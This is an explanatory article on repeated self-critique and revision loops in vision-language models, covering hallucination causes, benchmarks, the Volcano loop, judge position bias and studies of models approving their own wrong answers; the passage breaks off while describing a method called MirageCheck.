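# Repeated self-critique and revision in vision-language models: how many rounds help and what they cost

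## What a critique-and-revision loop is

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to read documents, describe photographs, count objects and look over medical scans. Some of the answers contain statements that the image does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. A critique-and-revision loop is one attempt to correct them. The model answers a question about an image, criticizes its own answer, writes a new answer based on that criticism, and may then repeat the critique and revision. The method can work without new training, which is much of its appeal. However, each repetition requires more calls to the model, and a revision can replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

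### How a VLM reads an image

Most VLMs have three parts. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which documents a family of open models, lists them as a vision encoder, a merger and a large language model. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). The merger then compresses every 2×2 block of neighbouring vectors into one vector, called a visual token, and the language model receives the image as a series of these tokens.

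*ResVision* (2026), a study by the AllSpark Team, reports that in the later model Qwen3.8, a patch measures 16×16 pixels and a visual token covers 32×32, so an 800×800 diagram becomes about 625 visual tokens. Google's Gemma 3 compresses images more. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), it divides an 896×896 image into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 visual tokens, each covering a square 56 pixels wide.

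The visual tokens then enter the language model's context as vectors, just as the words of the question do. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes this step for the Qwen 2.5 VL models. The language model writes its answer one token at a time, computing each new token from the visual tokens, the question and the text it has already produced. If the context also contains a draft and a critique, they influence the next answer along with the image.

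### Why the answer can depart from the image

Some detail never gets through the encoder in usable form. *ResVision* tested how well patterns of varying fineness could be reconstructed from Qwen3.8's visual tokens. The reconstruction fell below the paper's threshold of half the variance explained once a pattern repeated more than 0.77 times per token, or about once every 42 pixels. One of the paper's photographs shows a shoe 63 pixels wide with four white stripes. At the original size, the stripes fell across two visual tokens and the model counted three stripes. Enlarging the whole photograph fourfold added no new information about the shoe, but it spread the stripes across eight tokens, and the model counted four.

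In another of their experiments, the information survived encoding but the language model failed to use it. The team placed rows of 6 to 20 small shapes in a strip covered by ten visual tokens. A simple classifier recovered the number of shapes from those tokens every time. The language model was 93% to 100% correct when there were fewer shapes than tokens, 27% correct when the numbers were equal, and always wrong when there were more shapes than tokens. A critique that rereads the same tokens might correct this kind of error, but it can't recover detail that is missing from them.

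Then there are the language model's expectations, which the literature calls its prior. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, use the example of a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder. A model that expects a parrot may answer "parrot". They tested eleven open models on several hundred images of this kind, and the answer that the image supported won between 64% and 82% of the time. Two things moved the outcome, the clarity of the image and the strength of the expectation, and their effects simply added up on a log-odds scale:

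log-odds(image wins) = a · log(clarity) − b · (strength of prior) + c

Both weights, a and b, were reliably positive in ten of the eleven models. The equation accounted for only 3% to 10% of the variation between cases, so it describes a tendency but can't identify which particular answers to distrust.

Stronger commercial models have the same weakness. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 4,500 image-question pairs built around rare but real scenes, asking each question first without the image and then with it. When the answer without the image was wrong, GPT-5.5 kept it after receiving the image in 26% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 30%, and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B in 42.7%. Instructing Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to the image before answering lowered its rate slightly, to 40.6%, while instructing it to reason step by step raised the rate to 47.7%. A critique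 differs from step-by-step reasoning, but it also adds text to the context, so this result is a reason not to assume that a model examines the image more closely when it writes more.

*FADE* (2026) analysed only 50 answers, ten of them wrong. In those ten, the attention layers, which gather information from the image, still pushed the model towards the correct answer on average, but the feed-forward layers pushed it away more strongly. If this holds more widely, a fair share of visual errors occur even though the model has picked up the right evidence from the image, because the feed-forward layers outweigh it.

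### Draft, critique, revision, round

Suppose a photograph shows a car park with seven cars, one of them half behind a van. A user asks how many cars there are, and the VLM's first answer, the draft, is six. In a second call, the model receives the image, the question and the draft, with a request to look for mistakes. It responds with the critique that the count seems to leave out a car behind the van. In a third call, it receives all of that plus the critique and revises its answer to seven. One critique and one revision make a round, and the draft counts as round zero. Some loops, such as *Volcano* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023), end each round with a decision step, in which the model compares the old answer with the revised one and keeps one of them.

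The same loop can fail in more than one way. The critique might miss the error, leaving the answer at six and wasting the extra call. Or the first round might correct the count to seven, and a second critique might then mistake a reflection in a shop window for an eighth car. Stopping after round one would have kept the correct answer, but a deployed system doesn't have the true count to use in deciding when to stop.

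### The model's own judgment and outside information

The loop began with text, in *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), where one language model wrote an output, gave feedback on it and rewrote it for up to four iterations, with the earlier outputs and feedback kept in the prompt. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks. When the task was to write a sentence using a long list of given words, the score rose from 29.0 for the draft to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 over three iterations, so most of the gain came early. Mathematics scores improved by only 0.2 points or less. The main weakness there was the feedback, since ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was that everything looked good in 94% of cases. When an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong, the gain in mathematics grew to more than five points.

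In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) use the term "intrinsic self-correction" for a loop in which the model relies only on its own judgment, without feedback from people, other models or tools. On a sample of 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4 scored 95.5% with its first answers, 91.5% after one round of revision and 89.0% after two. They also found that several earlier successes had depended on access to the correct answers, because the experimenters had stopped the loop as soon as the model got a question right, so right answers were never revised. When the loop was stopped this way, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%.

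Huang and colleagues also objected to the word-list task because its original instructions for the draft were less informative than those for the feedback. When they wrote a fuller first instruction, the draft alone scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. Some of the apparent gain from revision can therefore come from the fuller instructions given at the feedback step.

These were 2023 models, and the size of the loss varied with the wording of the feedback prompt. GPT-4-Turbo lost 3.5 points after one round with one prompt and half a point with another. The broad lesson still holds. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and report that almost every new system for revising outputs now ties its critique to an outside signal, such as the result of running code or the output of a detector. They add that unaided self-correction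 is still somewhat useful when the model can check its answer against explicit constraints.

The line between the two kinds of loop is less clear with images. In the car park example, a model that rereads the same photograph and its own draft is relying on its own judgment. If a separate object detector supplies a list of seven car positions, the model has outside information. An enlarged crop of the area around the van falls somewhere between. All of its content comes from the original photograph, but it gives the model new visual tokens, which can make a large difference, as in the striped shoe example.

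A VLM can return to the image when it critiques its draft, but this doesn't necessarily give it an advantage over a text model, because the same encoder and language model produce both the draft and the critique. In *Why Reasoning Matters?*, a survey of reasoning with images, Bi, Liang and colleagues (2025) warn that a model's reflection on its own answer can itself contain hallucinations.

### Counting the errors

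Whether a loop helps depends partly on what one counts. The simplest test is POPE, introduced by Li, Du and colleagues (2023) in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, which uses yes/no questions about single objects, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The main version has 3,000 questions, six for each of 500 images, and the right answer is "yes" for exactly half of them. The absent objects are drawn at random, from the most common objects in the whole collection, or from objects that usually appear alongside those in the image. The last group is the hardest because it exploits learned associations between objects. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models in the original study, fell from 88.7% accuracy on random objects to 74.4% on this group.

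POPE results usually appear as an F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right) with recall R (the share of present objects to which it answers "yes"):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that answers "yes" to everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives it an F1 of 0.67 without using the image. One of the five models did this and two others came close, so the proportion of "yes" answers is worth checking alongside the F1.

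Even the method used to read a model's "yes" or "no" can change its POPE score. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) scored one model's answers to the hardest questions in two ways. The first compared the model's scores for two word forms that it never produced at that point in its output, and gave an F1 of 76.1. The second covered the forms that it did produce, and gave 82.2. This 6.1-point difference is larger than the improvement claimed in five of the six papers they surveyed, though they could not establish which procedure those papers used. A two-point gain on POPE is therefore weak evidence that a loop helps unless the draft and the revision were scored by the same procedure.

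POPE also misses the error in the car park example, because the model correctly recognises that there are cars. Open questions catch that sort of error. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduces MMHal-Bench, a test of 96 open questions on matters such as colour, number, position and objects that are not there. In one, the photograph shows five oysters and the model reports three. A text-only version of GPT-4 rates each response from 0 to 6, using a list of the image's contents and a human-written answer instead of the image itself. A rating below 3 means that the response contains a hallucination. The grader agreed with human judges on whether a response contained a hallucination in 94% of cases. With only 96 questions, a single changed verdict moves the hallucination rate by about one percentage point, so small differences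 between rounds are weak evidence of a real change.

When questions have one right answer, accuracy (the share of questions the model gets right) is an adequate measure. It is easy to understand, but it can include lucky guesses. Ma and colleagues found that models could correctly answer more than 15% of the items in existing tests of this kind without an image.

For questions about where an object is, the model draws a box around it. The box is usually scored by its overlap with the true box, calculated as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If two 100×100 boxes are offset sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 square pixels and cover 12,000, so the overlap is 0.67. At 50 pixels, it falls to 0.33. Many tests count a box as correct if the overlap is at least 0.5. A revision can therefore improve a box considerably without changing whether it counts as correct, though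 a very small move can change the result when the overlap is close to 0.5.

When a model writes free descriptions, it can lower its error count by saying less. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with CHAIR, an older measure of the share of objects mentioned in a caption that are not in the image. They gave the same models two requests with nearly the same meaning, one for "a short caption" and one for "a brief description". The second drew much longer captions from mPLUG-Owl, and its share of false objects rose from 14.8% to 30.2%. MMHal-Bench has a similar weakness. An uninformative response with no false claims gets a 3 and passes, and Sun and colleagues concede that short or evasive answers can score well.

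A critique-and-revision loop can lower its error rate simply by deleting details, which is the easiest response to criticism. If a draft mentions ten objects, two of them false, one revision might remove only the false ones while another also removes five of the true ones. Both revisions have an error rate of zero, but the second is a much worse description. Similarly, the answer "there are several cars" contains no error, but it does not answer the question about the car park. A fair test must therefore also count how many of the draft's correct details remain after revision.

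Anyone who runs such a loop, or judges a claim about one, needs to know whether another round lowers the error rate without removing correct details and, if so, whether the improvement is worth the extra time.

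## Setting up the loop: draft, critique, revision and decision

Volcano, the system with the decision step mentioned above, is a good worked example because its developers published its prompts, training data and tests of the separate steps. Lee and colleagues presented it in 2024 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They built it from LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM with 7 or 13 billion parameters, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the order of its calls is still a reasonable starting point for a new loop.

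### Volcano's calls

A single model makes every call and receives the image each time. Only the accompanying text changes.

| Call | Text sent with the image | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The question | An answer |
| Critique | The question and the current answer, with a request for feedback | Written feedback |
| Revision | The question, the current answer and the feedback, with a request to adjust the answer | A revised answer |
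| Decision | The question and both answers, as options A and B in random order | One letter |

If the revised answer is chosen, it becomes the current answer and a new round starts with another critique. If the old answer is chosen, the loop stops and returns it. Lee and colleagues capped the loop at three rounds, so a question takes at least four calls and at most ten.

In the car park example, suppose round one corrects the count to seven and the revision in round two changes it to eight. If the decision call selects seven, the loop stops with the right answer. If it selects eight, the right answer is lost unless a later critique happens to restore it, because Volcano keeps only the current answer and compares each revision only with that.

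In the decision call, the model compares the two answers with the image but doesn't see the critique, which favored one of them. This seems sensible, since a fluent but mistaken critique could otherwise mislead the model a second time.

The early stop suits Volcano because it uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so identical inputs give identical outputs. Once the old answer is kept, another round would start from the same image, question and answer, and would produce the same critique and revision. Only the order of the two options could change. In a loop that samples its text with some randomness, stopping early has a drawback, because a second critique might identify a problem that the first one missed.

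### Feedback from a model that could not see the images

Volcano's developers trained LLaVA-1.5 to write feedback and use it to revise answers. To make the training examples, they had another open VLM answer questions from an existing training set, then had gpt-3.5-turbo write feedback on those answers. Because this OpenAI model could not process images, it received captions and object details instead, along with the question, the VLM's answer and a reference answer. If an image had no object list, the model received only the caption in place of the image. The prompt told it to accept synonyms and to give feedback only where the answer needed it. For the revision examples, the developers used the existing reference answer as the target.

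This was a practical way to collect feedback at scale, but a critique could only cover what the captions and object lists mentioned. If neither included the half-hidden car, the text model could not detect it. The model could also derive a correct objection from the reference answer, with no visual basis. Lee and colleagues recognised this risk, since Volcano has no reference answer when it is in use, and they instructed the text model to focus on the image details.

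The revision examples have a related weakness. Each one pairs feedback from a model that had been given the right answer with a revision that is guaranteed to be right. In use, some of Volcano's feedback is wrong, and its training included few examples of ignoring wrong feedback. That may be one reason Volcano did worse when it accepted every revision.

### How much each step contributed

Lee and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model on the 96 open-ended questions of MMHal-Bench, removing steps from the loop or lowering the cap on rounds. The third column of the table below gives each hallucination rate as a number of questions.

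| Version | Hallucination rate | Questions out of 96 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft alone | 0.52 | 50 | 2.45 |
| Every revision accepted | 0.56 | 54 | 2.33 |
| Full loop, at most one round | 0.51 | 49 | 2.54 |
| Full loop, at most two rounds | 0.50 | 48 | 2.58 |
| Full loop, at most three rounds | 0.49 | 47 | 2.60 |

The original LLaVA-1.5 had a rate of 0.55, so Volcano's drafts were already better than its predecessor's answers before any critique. Comparing only the two finished systems would credit the loop with the full fall of 0.06, although half of it came from the extra training.

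With 96 questions, the standard error of a rate near one half is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 96) ≈ 0.05

which is larger than most of the differences in the table. A paired comparison is fairer, because every version answered the same questions, but it doesn't rescue the result. The full loop has three fewer hallucinated answers than the draft alone. In the most favourable case, only three verdicts changed and all three improved, which would happen by chance one time in eight. The second and third rounds contributed about one question each, which is no evidence that they help.

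The decision step has somewhat better support. The version that accepts every revision appears to run a single critique and revision, so it is closest to the full loop capped at one round, which gets about five more questions right. If exactly five answers changed, all from wrong to right, the probability of that happening by chance would be one in 32. The probability would be higher if other answers also changed in both directions. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model is better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones than at producing the right answer at first. The result fits that conclusion, but the sample is too small to establish it.

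The benefits were also uneven across the eight types of question in MMHal-Bench. Volcano averaged 2.42 on adversarial questions, compared with 1.25 for LLaVA-1.5, but only 1.75 on counting questions, compared with 2.5 for LLaVA-1.5. With twelve questions of each type, these differences are weak evidence, but the overall improvement may not apply to counting.

### Attention to the image during the critique

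Lee and colleagues used Volcano's attention weights to investigate why a critique might find an error that the same model has just made. These weights indicate how strongly the model draws on each part of its input when it computes a token. For questions where the revised answer beat the draft, they compared the model's attention to the image during the draft and during the feedback. Attention was stronger and spread over a wider area during the feedback. In one example, the model is asked the colour of a pot with red berries in it. The draft says red, and the feedback corrects this to silver. Attention fell mostly on the rim of the pot during the draft, but covered the whole image, including the pot and the berries, during the feedback.

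This is consistent with the model using more of the image during critique, at least when the critique succeeds. We can't conclude that the extra attention caused the success, because the analysis leaves out the revisions that failed. Attention to the image might have been just as strong when the feedback described an error that didn't exist.

The researchers averaged only the highest attention weights across layers, heads and tokens. They tried several methods and chose this one because it gave the clearest picture. They averaged as many tokens as the shorter text contained, so all of the shorter text counted, but only the tokens with the highest weights in the longer one. If the feedback was usually longer than the draft, as its fuller descriptions suggest, this method would favour the feedback even if the two texts had the same average attention.

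High attention doesn't always fall on the relevant part of an image either. *Visual Attention Never Fades* (2025) found that as a caption gets longer, attention increasingly concentrates on noisy visual tokens, often unrelated to the text the model is writing. Removing the image and checking whether the output changes is more informative. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) did this with reasoning models and found a gap of only 2.2% when the image was removed partway through. The same test on a critique step would show fairly directly whether the critique depends on the image.

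### The order of the answers in the decision step

Volcano shuffles the two answers because models often favour an option for its position, and recent models still do. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) tested five multimodal judges on 729 pairs of images, each with a caption and a human preference. All five favoured the image they received first. One agreed with the human choice 86.6% of the time when the preferred image came first and 45.1% when it came second. The effect is larger than random variation between calls. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a judge called qwen3.5 reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the order changed, compared with 10.5% when it received the same input again. For text comparisons, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports reversals in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge.

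Shuffling the order of the old and new answers spreads the bias evenly between them, but it doesn't make any single decision more reliable. If 40% of a model's decisions depend on the order, shuffling settles those cases at random, and half of those revisions are accepted regardless of their quality. In Volcano's loop, these random decisions also determine whether there is another round.

A better method is to ask twice, once in each order. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, combining the two orders raised agreement with the human choice by 2.3 to 5.7 points for four of the five judges, compared with asking once in a random order. The fifth judge, which had the smallest position bias, did not improve.

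The simplest way to combine the two letters is to accept a winner only if it wins in both orders. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* points out that this leaves the unstable pairs without a winner. That is less of a problem in a critique-and-revision loop, because the old answer is a natural default and stays unless the revision wins in both orders. This takes one more call per round, and the rule is cautious enough that it will sometimes reject a good revision. The image studies compared pictures, not two short answers about one picture, so builders should measure their own model's bias by running a sample of decisions in both orders.

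### Writing the critique prompt

Volcano's critique prompt is a generic request for feedback on the answer. A prompt like this needs only one call and works for any question, but the model can respond with general approval, as ChatGPT did with its mathematics solutions in *Self-Refine*. The alternative is to have the model check each claim separately.

More detailed critiques don't always lead to better corrections. *VISCO* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 VLMs on 1,645 answers to image questions. Adding a verdict and an explanation for each reasoning step consistently improved the corrections when people wrote the critiques. The same detail in model-written critiques had no consistent benefit and sometimes made the corrections worse. The models had particular trouble criticising what an answer said about the image, and they tended to avoid calling anything wrong.

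Wu and colleagues then changed the procedure with a method called LookBack. The model breaks each step of its answer into small questions, answers them from the image, and uses the results to write its critique. If the answer says that a toilet is directly behind a cat, the model has to answer "Is the toilet directly behind the cat?" They scored the corrections as the share of wrong answers put right minus the share of right answers made wrong. With LookBack, this score rose from 28.8 to 34.9 points for GPT-4o and from 5.5 to 11.7 for the much smaller InternVL2-8B. These are older models, but all four they tried improved, which is better evidence for claim-by-claim checking than anything in Volcano's ablations.

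LookBack needs more calls, so it makes most sense for long answers with many separate claims. The wording of the small questions probably matters too. Some models answer "yes" far too often on POPE, and "Is there a car behind the van?" is more likely to cause the same mistake than "What is behind the van?", which doesn't mention a car.

The prompt should also allow the model to find nothing wrong. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues, 2025) ends the critique with a yes/no field for whether the answer needs refinement. A "no" ends the loop after one extra call, whereas Volcano always writes a revision before it can stop. This paper's loop has no decision step, so every revision replaces the old answer. On visual mathematics questions, the loop raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 80.1% to 89.6%, while three smaller open models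 lost between 0.5 and 2.8 points. These results are for the whole loop and don't isolate the effect of the yes/no field.

Allowing the revision call to leave an answer unchanged is just as important. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) studied text models that reviewed their own work and found that they rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct, 18 in all. The revision kept the correct answer in 15 of these cases and replaced it with a wrong one in the other three. If it had changed all 18 answers, accuracy would have been lower than with no review. Ahmadpour and colleagues' revision prompt removes this protection by instructing the model to address every point in the critique.

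Some builders instead require the critique to list a fixed number of faults. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) asked a version of GPT-5 for exactly three flaws in its draft so that it could not simply approve it. The revision beat the draft in all ten trials, but every trial used the same request for a software project plan, and the same model judged the results. Freeman and colleagues warn that the three flaws may be matters of style.

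Requiring a critique to list a set number of faults forces the model to invent objections when the draft is a short, correct answer, such as a count of "seven". This is less of a problem for a project plan, which can easily have three flaws, but even for longer texts, more criticism isn't necessarily more useful. In *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026), a system for reviewing scientific papers removed an average of 4.7 concerns per paper from its reviews, and its coverage of the real issues changed by only 0.3 percentage points. For image questions, requiring a verdict on every claim is safer than requiring a set number of faults, because the model still has to check each claim but can conclude that all of them are correct.

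### What the model should see during the critique

A builder can run the critique in the conversation that produced the draft or in a new one containing only the material needed for the check. Continuing the conversation is convenient and keeps the user's earlier instructions, but it also keeps the reasoning that led to any error in the draft.

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) compared the two approaches by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts and asking Claude Opus 4.6 to find them. A review in a fresh conversation had an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original conversation, where the first review was still visible. A single review in the original conversation reached 27.1%, which was not significantly worse than the fresh one. The paper's first version had claimed that the fresh review was clearly better than this single review,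 but Song withdrew the claim after excluding a run whose records could not be verified. This small, single-author study covered only text, but it suggests that the context matters more in later rounds, when a continued conversation also contains earlier critiques. This build-up does not occur in Volcano, because each critique starts from the image, the question and the current answer.

How the prompt introduces the draft can also affect the critique. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gave text models identical errors, either as their own output or as someone else's. When the errors were presented as someone else's, the models used about 180% more words that signal a correction, such as "but" and "however", on one set of mathematics problems and 74% more on another. This is a reason to call the draft "a proposed answer" instead of "your answer". The change could also make a model more critical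 of correct answers, so it needs testing on both correct and incorrect drafts.

A fresh conversation has to include the image again, and in a continued one there is good reason to repeat it. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found that attention to the image peaks within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declines, while attention to the model's own text keeps growing. *Qwen Look Again* (2025) relates the decline to the image's share of the context:

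share = visual tokens / all tokens

If an image takes up 625 tokens and the question 125, the image accounts for 83% of the tokens. After another 1,750 tokens of reasoning and critique, its share falls to 25%, and adding a second copy of the image raises it to 40%. In the paper's derivation, this share sets an upper limit on the image's influence, so a second copy raises the limit but doesn't guarantee more influence.

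Showing the model the image again has a modest measured benefit. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, inserted the image again at four points while open VLMs were reasoning. Attention to the image jumped each time, and accuracy was around 1.5% higher than with ordinary reasoning. Inserting a sentence such as "I need to see the image" helped less. These models wrote long chains of reasoning, so a loop with a one-line draft and a short critique probably has less to gain. A second copy of the image at the same size also can't recover detail that the encoder lost.

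### A prompt sequence for one image question

The following sequence combines these choices for the car park photograph. Every call starts a new conversation with the image and the question "How many cars are in the car park?"

1. **Draft.** "Give the number of cars and say where each one is."
2. **Critique.** Add the draft. "This is a proposed answer. Check each claim in it against the image and mark it supported, contradicted or unclear, with the visible evidence. Then look for cars that it leaves out. If nothing needs correcting, end with NO CHANGE." If the model returns NO CHANGE, stop and keep the draft.
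3. **Revision.** Add the draft and the critique. "Correct the answer only where the image supports the criticism, and keep all other details. If the criticism is mistaken, return the answer unchanged." If the answer is unchanged, stop.
4. **Decision.** Add the two answers as A and B, without the critique. "Which answer does the image support better? Reply with A or B." Repeat the call with the answers swapped. Accept the revision only if it wins both times, and otherwise stop and keep the old answer.

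A full first round takes five calls, or two if the draft passes the critique. The first prompt asks for locations so that the critique has something to check, since "six" alone doesn't show which car is missing. In a further round, the accepted revision replaces the draft in step 2, and the earlier critique is left out of the prompt.

Researchers have tested the parts of this sequence separately, several only on text. A builder should therefore first try the full sequence on images with known answers and save every draft, critique, revision and decision. If the final answer is wrong, those records show whether the critique missed the error, the revision failed to fix it, or the decision step rejected a good correction.

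## Checking the critic: how often models accept their own visual errors

A critique helps only if the model treats wrong drafts differently from right ones. A false acceptance occurs when the model approves a wrong answer, such as a count of six cars when the image shows seven. A false rejection occurs when it calls a right answer wrong, which may prompt a revision that can only make the answer worse. False acceptance is usually the larger problem on images, and in medicine some models approve nearly every answer.

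### Why a picture is harder to check than an equation

Solving the equation x³ + 2x = 33 takes some algebra or guesswork, but checking a proposed solution of x = 3 takes one substitution (27 + 6 = 33). Even someone who couldn't have solved the equation can do that check.

There is no such shortcut for checking a proposed answer of six cars. The model has to find the cars again, including the one behind the van that it missed in its draft, so its second look can easily fail for the same reason as the first.

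Researchers call the advantage of checking over producing the generation-verification gap. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure it by letting a model filter its own answers:

gap = accuracy of the answers it approves − accuracy of all its answers

They tested text models on mathematics, where checking ought to be easy, and the smallest models still had a gap of zero or less with nearly every checking method. Most models also failed to improve themselves on information retrieval, which is arguably closer than mathematics to reading a detail off an image.

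Checking might be easier for a second reason, which could apply to pictures. A model may recognise a fact that it can't recall, partly because a yes/no verdict only requires a choice between two words (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026, *The Future of Facts*). Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found an advantage of this kind in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs, then asked it about each object it had invented, for example "Is there a clock in the image?", and deleted the object if it answered "no". The share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 49% to 36%, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 14.3% to 9.3%.

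That is a real improvement, but the same figures imply a high rate of false acceptance. Out of 1,000 mentioned objects, 143 were invented. Deleting 55 of them leaves 88 out of 945, or 9.3%, so the check caught about 39% of the inventions and the model confirmed the other 61%. The test also covered only invented objects, so a model that answered "no" to everything would have scored perfectly.

### Six models check their own medical answers

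*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough study of the problem, tested six open VLMs on five sets of questions about medical images, using an auditing procedure called VeriMap. Each model first answered a question. The same model then received that answer in a new conversation, along with the image and the question, and judged it correct or incorrect. The model couldn't revise the answer, so the verdict measured only its checking.

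A separate text model judged whether each answer was correct by comparing it with the reference answer. This model did not receive the image or the critic's verdict. An expert agreed with its labels on 98 of 100 sampled answers.

On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Their verdicts were wrong 48.5% of the time, barely better than chance. The table gives the results by model. The false rejection rates are calculated from the balanced accuracy that Jin and colleagues report, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected.

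| Model | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Odds ratio for own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46% | 36% | 2.37 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56% | 30% | 3.17 |
| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 20% | 2.32 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77% | 17% | 8.53 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 87% | 7% | 5.38 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 92% | 3% | 4.36 |

The models that accept fewer wrong answers also reject more right ones. They differ mainly in how readily they approve an answer, and much less in how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. Overall, they accepted about 81% of right answers and 71% of wrong ones, so approval is very weak evidence that an answer is right. In a later part of the study, an average of 41% of drafts were right. At that rate, about 45% of approved drafts would be right.

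The results varied with the type of question, such as identifying an organ or measuring something, but no type was reliably safe.

### Why a model's own errors are the hardest to catch

Jin and colleagues then asked whether models are especially lenient towards their own mistakes. All six models judged every wrong answer that any of the six had produced, without knowing which model had written it, for a total of 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 answers. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much more lenient models were when checking their own errors, after controlling for each checker's general leniency and how acceptable each model's errors were to all the checkers.

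The last column of the table gives this extra leniency as an odds ratio. The odds of acceptance are the probability of accepting an answer divided by the probability of rejecting it. If a model accepts half of other models' errors, its odds are 1. It would then accept 70% of its own comparable errors with an odds ratio of 2.32, and 90% with an odds ratio of 8.53.

Some of this is expected, because a model's own errors all come from questions it got wrong, while other models' errors include some on questions it can answer. The regression has a term for each pairing of checker and question, which should account for part of that difference, but it doesn't show what causes the rest.

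A model's general preference for its own answers, right or wrong, could also produce the effect. In a balanced sample of 1,200 answers, the preference was on average 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers than for right ones, so a general preference doesn't fully explain the effect. The six models differed widely, though, and MedGemma, which has by far the largest odds ratio, favoured its own right and wrong answers about equally.

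Whatever the cause, a builder who tests a critic on another model's mistakes will probably get too favourable a result.

### Swapping the image and hiding the answer

Jin and colleagues tested how much the verdict depends on the image by replacing each image with the most similar one from the same dataset and type of question, then repeating the check. The models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the right ones. Changing the image therefore had some effect, but it removed approvals of right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. The replacement may sometimes have shown the same medical finding, so this doesn't prove that the models ignored the image. In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that models picked the best of their own answers to geometry problems about as well without the diagram as with it.

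Directing the model to the right part of the image didn't clearly help either. On scans with expert-drawn boxes, marking the relevant region lowered acceptance by 7.6 points for wrong answers and 6.4 points for right ones. Cropping the scan to that region lowered acceptance more for right answers (23.8 points) than for wrong ones (13.7 points). Both results are uncertain because the set had only 42 images.

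Another possibility is that the draft sways the checker, so Jin and colleagues had the models answer the question again without seeing it. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. When they rescored 1,503 of these cases, only 125 of the new answers (8.3%) were correct. Hiding the draft removes its influence, but the model is still working from the same image with the same weaknesses.

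Showing the model its draft is also risky. In a test of Phi-4, researchers took 255 questions where the model had approved its draft and submitted a conflicting answer to the same check. The model approved the conflicting answer too in 187 cases. Of the 255 pairs, 68 had one "yes" and one "no" answer, and the model approved both answers in 63 of those.

Giving models evidence that settled the question did help. Jin and colleagues asked five models to check whether the centre of a boxed region lay left or right of the middle of a scan, or above or below it. The models gave a correct verdict in 48.3% of calls with no extra information, 44.3% with a true but irrelevant coordinate, and 57.3% with the relevant coordinate. Even with the relevant coordinate, more than 40% of calls produced a wrong or unusable verdict, so obtaining the right evidence and drawing the right conclusion from it are separate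 difficulties.

### What happens when the verdict drives a loop

In a further experiment, the model received the checker's verdict and explanation and then answered again, for up to five turns. Average accuracy over 6,000 runs fell from 41.20% to 38.58%. Depending on the dataset, the loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers, while 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong but approved by the checker.

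These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many correct drafts the loop made wrong. About 59 in every 100 drafts were wrong to begin with, so the loop corrected between 1 and 3.5 of them. Since accuracy still fell by 2.6 points, it must have introduced errors into between 3.5 and 6 of the 41 correct drafts. The revision prompt may have contributed, because it asked for "a corrected answer" without offering the option of keeping the old one.

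### MirageCheck

Jin and colleagues' fix, MirageCheck, re-examines only the answers that the first check accepted. The same model makes every call, each time in a new conversation. For example, if the model drafts "six cars, none of them behind the van" and then approves this answer, MirageCheck has the model examine it again.

1. **Contrast.** The model answers the question again without seeing the draft, and this time gives "seven cars, one of them behind the van". Another call receives both answers but not the image, and turns their disagreement into a neutral question: "What is visible behind the van?"
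2. **Measure.** A new call receives the image and this question, but neither answer. It returns "the back half of a red car". This observation is now fixed.
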